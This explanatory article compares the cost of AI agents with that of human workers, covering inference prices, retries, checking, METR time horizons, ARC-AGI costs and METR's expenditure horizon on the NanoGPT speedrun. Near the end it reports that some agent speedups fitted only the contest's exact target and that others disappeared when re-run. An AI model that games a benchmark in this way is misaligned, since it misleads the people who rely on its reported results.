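# Are AI agents cheaper than human workers once inference, retries and supervision are counted?

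## What has to be counted, and when an agent is cheaper

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. People give agents work they would otherwise pay a programmer, an analyst or a support clerk to do. Whether that saves money depends on the price of running the model, how often the results are good enough to use, and how much paid human time goes into checking them.

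The price of running an agent is the easy part to calculate. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, which are units of text about three quarters of an English word long. Running a trained model is called inference, so the inference cost of a task is the number of tokens used times their price. The cost ratio is the inference cost divided by the human cost, which is what an employer would pay a person for the same task. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this kind of comparison in his estimates of what agents cost per hour.

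A cost ratio compares the price of an agent's attempt with the price of a human's finished job, but some attempts fail. The acceptance rate is the share of attempts whose result is good enough to use. Supervision is the paid time people spend instructing the agent and checking and correcting its work. The figure to compare with the human cost is the cost per accepted task, which is the total cost of inference, failed attempts, supervision and work people have to redo, divided by the number of tasks finished to standard.

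### Task length and the 50% time horizon

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. The usual way of describing this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software tasks lasting from a second to 30 hours, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and had each agent try each task about eight times. For every agent they then fitted a curve:

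*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. In 2025 this was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

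METR publishes newer measurements on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which since May 2026 has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes humans. METR also warns on the page against reading it as the time an agent can run by itself, and agents typically take a fraction of the human time on the tasks they complete.

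A second warning, more important for costs, is that METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs. They are self-contained and come with full instructions, and a program scores them. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. An employer who reads a success rate off the curve will therefore tend to overestimate the acceptance rate.

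The human cost is also uncertain, because it depends on who does the work. METR timed capable people who were new to the project. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, which leaves far less for an agent to save.

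### The cost rule

Suppose a firm gives a task to an agent once, has someone check the result, and pays a person to do the job from scratch if the result is no good. Let *a* be the inference cost of the attempt, *r* the cost of checking it, *p* the acceptance rate and *H* the human cost. The firm always pays *a* + *r*, and with probability 1 − *p* it pays *H* as well. The expected cost is

*a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*

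Going straight to a person costs *H*, so the agent saves money only when

*a* + *r* < *pH*

The attempt and the check together have to cost less than the human work they can be expected to replace.

In a hypothetical example, a task takes two hours at $75 an hour, so *H* is $150. The tokens cost $4.50, and the check takes 20 minutes, or $25.

| Case | *a* | *r* | *p* | Expected cost | Saving against $150 |
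|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4.50 | $25 | 0.5 | $104.50 | $45.50 |
| Agent succeeds less often | $4.50 | $25 | 0.2 | $149.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking takes an hour | $4.50 | $75 | 0.5 | $154.50 | −$4.50 |
| Inference ten times cheaper | $0.45 | $25 | 0.5 | $100.45 | $49.55 |

The cost ratio is 3% in each of the first three rows, yet the agent loses money in one of them. Token prices have been falling fast, but a tenfold cut would save only $4.05 in this example, because nearly all the remaining cost is human time. Halving the checking time would save $12.50, and raising the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.6 would save $15. Inference can be a larger cost in other cases. If the same attempt used $50 of tokens, the firm would just break even at *p* = 0.5.

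The firm can have the agent retry a failed task instead of passing it to a person. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, regardless of earlier attempts, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the expected cost is (*a* + *r*)/*p*. In the starting case that is $59, compared with $104.50. The break-even condition is the same as before.

Real attempts are seldom independent in this way. A model that misunderstands a library on one attempt will probably misunderstand it on the next. METR reports this pattern for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

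If the example follows that pattern and the agent solves the mixed third of tasks half the time, the first attempt still succeeds on half of all tasks. But the agent can never solve two thirds of the tasks it fails, so a second attempt has only a one in six chance of success. That attempt costs $29.50 and saves an average of $25 of human work, so the firm should try once and then call a person. If it retried until the agent succeeded, it would keep paying indefinitely for the third of tasks the agent never solves. Switching to a different model helps less than one might hope, because Kwa and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

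*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced the published measure closest to the rule. The measure, also called cost-of-pass, divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate. This is the retry formula when checking costs nothing, and it assumes independent attempts. The paper also adds a human expert as a fallback and counts the cheaper option for each problem. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the expected cost per problem was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with o3-mini, which reasons at length and costs more per token.

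Picking the cheaper option for each problem assumes the buyer knows beforehand which problems the model can solve. Assuming that checking answers is free is a bigger problem, as Erol and colleagues show with a model that guesses at random. On a hard multiple-choice science test, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real model. That advantage disappears once someone has to be paid to tell right guesses from wrong ones. Erol and colleagues list verification and waiting time among the costs their main results omit, and show how a user could add them.

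The rule includes *r* but still assumes that checking catches every bad result. If a bad result goes unnoticed in 2% of tasks and costs $2,500 to fix, the expected loss is $50 a task, more than the whole saving in the starting case. People make mistakes too, so only the agent's loss beyond theirs counts. The agent's speed can offset such losses, since a firm may pay more for an answer this afternoon than for the same answer next week. The firm must also pay to connect the agent to its systems, write its instructions and train the staff who will use it. If set-up costs $50,000 and each task saves $45.50, the firm recovers the cost after about 1,100 tasks.

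### What AI can do and what it pays to automate

Before agents came into wide use, economists had already distinguished between tasks AI could do and tasks worth paying to automate. Most earlier studies had measured exposure, the share of tasks that AI might be able to do. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which exposed tasks a firm would find worth paying to automate. They chose computer vision, software that recognises things in images, because its costs were better understood. With this technology, whether automation was worthwhile depended almost entirely on set-up costs.

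"Beyond AI Exposure" identified 414 vision tasks in non-farm businesses, such as interpreting X-ray images, from the US Labor Department's catalogue of job tasks. It surveyed people familiar with each job about how accurate the work had to be, estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years, and compared the total with the pay it would replace at each firm. The engineering alone came to $1.765 million at the start and $242,840 a year in upkeep. Its example of a firm that should not automate is a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year.

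Most firms were like the bakery. Tasks accounting for only 23% of the pay for vision work were worth automating, and even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If a single system could do a given task for the whole economy, the 23% would rise to 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because a system trained on one firm's images may not suit another's and signing up thousands of separate firms is slow and costly.

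A firm that rents a language model can have a small set-up bill, because the provider has already built the model and spreads the expense over all its customers. By contrast, the vision system's initial engineering bill would take nearly 39,000 tasks to recover at the $45.50 per task of the starting case. But the vision study assumed a system as accurate as the worker it replaced, and left out the costs of failed attempts and checking, which can make an agent more expensive than a worker. Svanberg and colleagues expected their reasoning to carry over to language models because many uses would still need extra training on a firm's own data, though they granted that language skills transfer between settings better than vision does. The 23% is best read as a figure about custom-built vision systems at early-2020s prices.

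*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, revises the method by letting a firm automate part of a task. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, so it is often cheapest to leave the hardest part to a person. The share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating depends heavily on how widely the development cost is shared. When firms built their own systems, the share was 10.8%, with full automation accounting for only 2.4 percentage points of it. It rose to 96.7% when an industry group shared one system, and to 99.6% when the whole economy did. Sharing does not reduce the cost of checking an agent's work, which every customer pays on every task.

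Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, had already used the older 23% to estimate how much AI of all kinds would add to American productivity over ten years. He took 20% of work as exposed to AI and 23% of that as profitable to automate, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with AI assistants suggested labour savings of 27% on such tasks, or 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%, which he lowered to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder to learn.

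Acemoglu wrote in a footnote that applying the vision figure to all AI was "not an innocuous step", and that he had no other source. If the 23% is replaced with the 88% from the same vision study, his formula gives about 2.5%, nearly four times as much. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called his analysis "somewhat suspect" even for the effects he did consider. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other inputs into the same formula and came to very different conclusions.

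In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Acemoglu still estimated that AI would profitably automate about 5% of tasks in the near term and raise productivity by about 0.55% over a decade. He argued that automation pays only where machines are significantly cheaper or better than people, and the cost of fitting them into a business can use up a small advantage.

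## The price of inference and the number of tokens a task uses

The inference cost of a task of fixed difficulty, *a* in the cost rule, falls steeply every year. Firms may still pay more per task than before because they move to stronger models, which often use more tokens.

Suppose an agent uses a million tokens to do a task, at a cost of $10. A year later, a new model can do the task equally well for $1, but the firm instead buys the best model available, which uses four million tokens at $15 per million, for a total of $60. The firm's inference cost has risen sixfold even though the price of the old ability has fallen tenfold. If a person would charge $150 for the job, the $60 model is a better buy than the $1 model only if it raises the acceptance rate by about 40 percentage points.

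*GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compares the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model sold in July 2026. The largest, Sol, scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. The smallest, Luna, scored 51 at about a fifth of the cost per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored one point more than Sol and cost about three times as much.

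### Falling prices at a fixed score

Most measurements track the fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given test. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI traced this price on six tests. One was GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. A year later Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for $0.50, and by December 2024 Phi 4 beat it for $0.12. Epoch estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

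The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already named the trend "LLMflation" and estimated it at tenfold a year. According to the LessWrong essay *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, that figure describes models scoring above 43 on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. In Epoch's data, the price of that level of performance fell at a similar pace, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024. But GPT-3 could not do the work people now give to agents, and neither could a model that scores 33% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. An employer therefore learns little about the price of an agent from the falling price of such models.

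Epoch's 2025 figures are also limited because they measure the price per token. Reasoning models can cost less per token and still cost more per question, because they write out long chains of working before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of whole tests in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.

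Their third test, SWE-bench Verified, asks models to fix real software bugs and is the closest of the three to an agent's job. The central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall per year, but it came from only 13 data points, and the 90% interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half.

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the top score at the time. That cost rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year on the same tests. They associated roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending on inference, but a much smaller share on the other two tests.

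*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch's newer report, from September 2026, on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In the main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later did so for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall.

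Roodman and Bye give the interval between the two models as just under 18 months, counting from 31 January 2025. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of reasoning, dates the official release of o3 to 16 April, which would make the fall faster. Even over 18 months, the fall is about 80-fold a year, far above the 13-fold average. The example comes from the early period, when costs fall fastest. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

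### Why the estimates differ

A much slower fall appears in the price index of Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu took the list prices of about 500 models, estimated each model's ability from its scores on up to 64 tests, and fitted the equation

log *p* = α + β*θ* + δ

Here *p* is the price per token, *θ* is the model's ability, and *β* measures how much the price rises with ability. The term *δ* varies by month and tracks how prices changed at constant ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, prices at constant ability fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of about 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

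| Source | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model reaching a score | To early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole test, using models with the best score for their price | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

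Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while the other studies track only its cheapest models. This explains part of the gap but cannot be the main reason for it, because the price per token still fell just 37% a year when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above the median ability of January 2025.

The number of tokens probably matters more. Epoch's 2026 measure includes any way of reaching a given score, such as using a strong new model on a low reasoning setting that answers in a few words. A price per token misses the saving from using fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found a slower rate of price decline than Epoch's 2025 figures, partly, they say, because they counted tokens and the new reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 used more of them. They also note that their data begin a year or more later and so leave out the earliest price cuts.

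The tests are another source of disagreement. A model that saw a test's questions in training can score highly at low cost without being able to do comparable work. Zhu was able to check nine of the tests that anchor his ability scale and found signs consistent with this in six. Without those six, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated fall slowed to 29% a year and its interval included zero.

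In Zhu's index, the list price of any one model fell only about 7% a year, so a firm that built its agent around one model and never switched would have saved very little. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that cost about as much as the weaker ones they replaced. Half of the improvement came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

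These are all prices per token, but employers care more about the price per completed task. Zhu could not establish whether that price fell or rose. One of his series is compatible with anything from a 46% yearly fall to a fourfold yearly rise. He had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. He has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so it does not contradict the 13-fold figure.

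A firm that keeps doing the same task and is willing to switch models can reasonably expect its cost per task to fall 5-fold to 13-fold a year, though the evidence is weakest for software work. A firm that always wants the best model can expect its cost per task to hold steady or rise. Both estimates are based on the prices providers charge, which Zhu notes may be far from the providers' own inference costs because of subsidies and pricing strategy.

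### The o3 runs on ARC-AGI

The best-known expensive AI result is o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from ARC Prize. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 of these puzzles (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The model scored 75.7% with 6 sampled answers per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing.

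OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so the dollar figures were estimates, and they changed twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported the first estimate for the low setting as $6,677 for a separate set of 400 puzzles, or about $17 a puzzle. ARC Prize did not publish a cost for the high setting, but 172 times $17 is about $2,900, close to the commonly quoted $3,000.

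In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version of the test, therefore gives $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* said the high setting might cost $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize revised the figures again, using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

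| Estimate | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $17 | About $3,000 |
| March to May 2025 | $200 | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $27 | $4,560 |

Only the assumed price per token changed. o3's scores were the same, and it still used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle at the low setting and 57 million at the high one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so on the latest prices o3 cost about five times as much as a person at the low setting and about 900 times as much at the high one. The high setting solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100 for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

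By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 a puzzle and 92.5% for $2.33, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The $0.67 result beats o3's high setting at less than a six-thousandth of the price, and costs about an eighth of what a person does. This fall in price is more extreme than any average in the studies above, partly because o3's 1,024 samples per puzzle were a wasteful way to reach its score.

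ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles. The best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. Opus 4.8 scored 72% at $2.74 a puzzle. People cost about $17 a puzzle, including a fee for turning up, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*.

AI became expensive again on the foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a run that cost close to $20,000, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 under the standard test conditions. With software that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9% for $18,817.

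Those sums are for whole runs. Human players cost about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed, so $18,817 would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts. GPT-6 Astra could do almost everything in the test, but a firm that needed such games played would have had reason to compare its price with that of hiring people.

The same runs show that more reasoning can make a task cheaper. Under the standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning switched off and scored 35.2%. At the highest reasoning setting, it cost about half as much and scored far higher, probably because a model that has understood a game needs fewer moves to finish it. The added software also cut costs, reducing total token use by 49% across the cases that GPT-6 Astra solved both with and without it. An agent's cost therefore depends on how engineers set it up as well as on the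 model they choose.

### Total bills and the price of an agent-hour

Companies' spending on agents can grow quickly even while tokens get cheaper. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that tracks token use, found that the volume of tokens going to agents grew faster than the price per token fell. Prices fell partly because providers store and reuse text that a model has already processed and send agents' requests to cheaper models.

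A firm's total bill can rise while the cost of each task falls. Suppose a firm gives agents 10,000 tasks a month at $4.50 each and pays $45,000. If the cost drops to $1.50 and the firm responds by giving them 100,000 tasks, it pays $150,000. Its bill has more than tripled, although each task costs a third of what it did. The bill would also have more than tripled if the firm had kept to 10,000 tasks but each had used over three times as many tokens. The firm has to count its tasks to tell these cases apart.

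A firm can spend little on agents and still find them useful. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents mostly either do a task for less than a person would charge or cannot do it at all. If so, a firm spends little on the tasks agents can do, gains a lot from them, and has no reason to spend more.

Budgets are also hard to set in advance, because a firm can know the exact price of a token without knowing how many tokens its next task will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested whether models could predict their token use before starting a coding task, and found that even frontier models struggled.

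Some firms calculate an hourly rate instead. SaaStr's *An hour with our top AI agent cost $13.42* (2026) reports a 61-minute session in which the company's marketing agent took 125 actions and added 652 lines to its files. SaaStr compared the $13.42 with California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour. This comparison ignores how much work the agent does, and in an hour it may do a day's human work or nothing useful. Ord uses a fairer rate, dividing the agent's cost by the time a person would have needed for the same task.

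The hourly cost also varies greatly between models. In October 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI used agent-hour costs and data on memory chips to estimate how many agents the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes the estimate as 33 to 171 million agents if they use frontier models, and billions if they use efficient open ones. The same chips could therefore run more than ten times as many agents if users accepted the efficient open models.

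## Failed attempts, longer tasks, and whether cost or ability is the limit

Ord asked how his hourly rate for agents changes as they take on longer tasks. If the best agents each year handle tasks three times as long at three times the cost, they stay as competitive with people as before. But if cost grows faster than task length, the newest agents become less competitive on price even as they become more capable.

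### Ord's hourly rates

METR's headline time horizons can't show whether cost or ability is the limit, because METR lets each agent keep working until extra spending stops improving its results, and sometimes far past that point. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) therefore uses a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that plots the 50% time horizon each model reaches against the amount it may spend on a task. The human line is nearly straight, since eight hours of a programmer's time cost about eight times as much as one. The agents' curves climb steeply and then flatten.

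An agent with a budget of *B* dollars per task reaches a horizon of *T*(*B*), so its hourly cost is *B*/*T*(*B*). This cost falls as long as a 1% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 1%. It is lowest where a 1% larger budget lengthens the horizon by exactly 1%, which Ord calls the sweet spot. He puts the saturation point where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

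| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmer | $120 | About the same at any length |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its curve flattens |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 90-minute tasks |

On tasks it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a programmer. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord took this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He compared the record horizons to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not practical, and concluded that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

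The evidence is thin, because the chart covers only a few models and Ord did not plot their costs against their release dates. METR had also estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from the price of the older o1. Ord was puzzled by how expensive these models looked and thought their true costs might be several times lower. He says in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the data were enough to raise the question "but not to really answer it".

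### What a successful attempt costs

In March 2026 the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published a reply by Anders Cairns Woodruff, who used METR's records of individual attempts. For each model, Woodruff calculated the cost ratios of successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% horizon. The ratio was about 3% for current frontier models, the same as in the starting case of the cost rule, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

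Woodruff also asked how much a tight budget would limit agents. Woodruff multiplied an agent's chance of solving a task of a given length by the chance that the solution costs less than a set fraction of the human price. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least one half. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no cap or the cap was a quarter or a thirty-second of the human cost. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who helped write the original time horizon paper reports similar growth, about sixfold in nine months, but warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

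The two analyses disagree mainly because of how METR accounts for budgets in its chart. METR counts any attempt not finished within the budget as a failure, and fits each point on a curve, a single horizon, to the results on all tasks, short and long. A larger budget lets the agent finish some four-hour tasks, and those successes raise the fitted horizon to, say, 1.6 hours. Ord's method then divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours.

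When GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only when its budget exceeded $10 per task. Woodruff found that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost of successful work by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, a trend across them is hard to trust.

Woodruff's objection holds for successful attempts, since a firm whose agent finishes for $1.29 does not pay the rest of the $10 budget. But failed attempts can use the whole budget. If GPT-5 failed half the time and every failure used the full $10, each success would cost an average of $11.29, counting $1.29 for the success and $10 for one failure. That is about 6% of the $180 a human would cost for a 90-minute task at Ord's rate. When Woodruff included failures, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend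 heavily on tasks they fail, but changed little for most other models.

The 3% figure also has weaknesses. Agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. Woodruff had only total token counts for most attempts, and priced them at the average of the input and output rates. Because a program scores METR's tasks, the figure includes no pay for supervision. It is good evidence that inference is a small part of the total cost, but it gives little indication of how large that cost is.

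Greenblatt (2026) made a related argument a month earlier in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. It argued that rising spending is harmless if agents are taking on bigger jobs, for which a person would also charge more, but a problem if agents spend more relative to the human cost of the same job. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the harmless kind, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

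Ord answered with METR's actual curves. At small budgets, the returns to spending looked even better than Greenblatt had supposed, with some horizons growing as fast as the fifth power of spending. But newer OpenAI models were not always cheaper, because the curves for models such as o1 and o3 crossed. Greenblatt replied that METR's curves show only what happens when an attempt is cut off early. An agent that leaves an essential step until its budget has nearly run out will appear to fail at any lower budget, even if it could have done the job cheaply when told to economise. Ord accepted the point, so the costs at his sweet spots may also be overestimates.

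### High costs at launch

Ord compared only models that were state of the art when they came out, and the price of any given ability falls quickly after that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that he therefore mistook a temporary cost for a lasting one. In its hypothetical example, the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. Epoch puts the fall in cost at five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

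When Ord drew attention to o3's cost on ARC-AGI, many people told him it would soon come down. Ord (2025) reported that the estimate had instead risen tenfold by April 2025, but only because ARC Prize had changed the price it assumed. Matching o3's score has since become far cheaper.

Epoch and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because Ord had also written that firms might need to wait for the cost of a new ability to fall. At Epoch's rates of decline, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the programmer's $120 in about six to eight months. Firms would face a similar wait for each new ability priced that high. Epoch adds that the decline could slow, because very small models may never make good agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

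### Tasks beyond the horizon

Cheaper tokens help much less on tasks the agent usually fails. Ord had suggested a simple model of failure, in which the agent runs the same risk of going wrong in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is its 50% horizon. The agent succeeds on a quarter of tasks twice as long as its horizon, and on about one in a thousand of those ten times as long. At the other end, it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks a seventieth as long as the horizon. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, that means tasks of less than two minutes.

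A reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord thinks is probably right, suggests that the risk declines as a task goes on. Hamilton's curve replaces *t*/*h* in the exponent with (*t*/*h*)^0.6. Compared with constant risk, it predicts a higher success rate on very long tasks, about one in 16 attempts at ten times the horizon, and a lower one on short tasks. METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which is between the factor of about three implied by constant risk and the six to seven implied by Hamilton's curve.

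Either curve can be used with the cost rule, under which an agent saves money only when *a* + *r* < *pH*. The table shows the longest task worth giving to an agent, as a multiple of the agent's 50% horizon. It assumes that the ratio of inference cost to human cost is the same at every task length.

| Inference, share of human cost | Checking, share of human cost | Constant risk | Declining risk |
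|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Free | 5.1 | 15 |
| 0.3% | Free | 8.4 | 35 |
| 3% | 10% | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.3% | 10% | 3.3 | 7.2 |

When checking is free, a tenfold cut in token prices raises the limit considerably. When checking costs a tenth of the human price, the same cut raises it only from 2.9 to 3.3 horizons, or from 6.0 to 7.2. Doubling the horizon doubles the limit in every row. On these assumptions, firms that pay for checking would need better agents, not just cheaper ones, to automate much longer tasks.

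Margot Stakenborg reached a similar conclusion with a model combining Ord's failure curve with real inference prices. Ord agreed that firms cannot economically use agents on tasks much longer than the agents' horizons, even with many attempts, and that falling prices alone will not change this. He added that if Hamilton's curve is right, the cost of human checking may be the obstacle to running an agent repeatedly.

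### The budget at which people become the better buy

A time horizon suits tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Other work has no natural end. For example, a programmer can nearly always make a program a little faster. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring such work by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more below that budget, and the person achieves more above it.

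METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most prolific told METR that they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements that sped up training by a combined 9.8%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other improvements to estimate that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

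Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the price of human work includes failed attempts too. It leaves out much of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas, and the work of the researchers whose papers they drew on. The true cost of the contributors' progress may therefore be higher, which would favour the agents.

METR then set agents to work on the record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on a single run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran the programs, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and finished with a speedup of about 1.5%, compared with the 4% expected from $10,000 of human labour at METR's rate.

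The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because they fitted the contest's exact target. The expenditure horizons still count the rejected speedup.

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget does not necessarily beat a person on $10,000 if the firm runs it ten times. METR compares the work to picking apples, where the agent can reach only the lower ones. Once it has made the improvements it is capable of, a second run adds little. People can make improvements that the agent can't, so their returns fall more slowly. The human labour needed for a 1% speedup stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

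For the same reason, a firm should usually switch from the agent to a person before it reaches the expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent's first $500 buys a 1% speedup and its next $2,000 buys only another 0.2%. At $2,500 the agent is still ahead, with a 1.2% speedup against the 1% a person would achieve for the same money. But a firm that stopped the agent at $500 and spent the other $2,000 on a person would get 1.8%.

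The dollar figures depend heavily on how much human labour costs for a 1% speedup. If it costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 shrinks to $120, and if it costs $10,000, it grows to $14,400. METR's set-up was wasteful. Agents had 32 graphics chips available at all times, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would raise the best speedup the agents reached, which suggests that ability limited them more than cost did.

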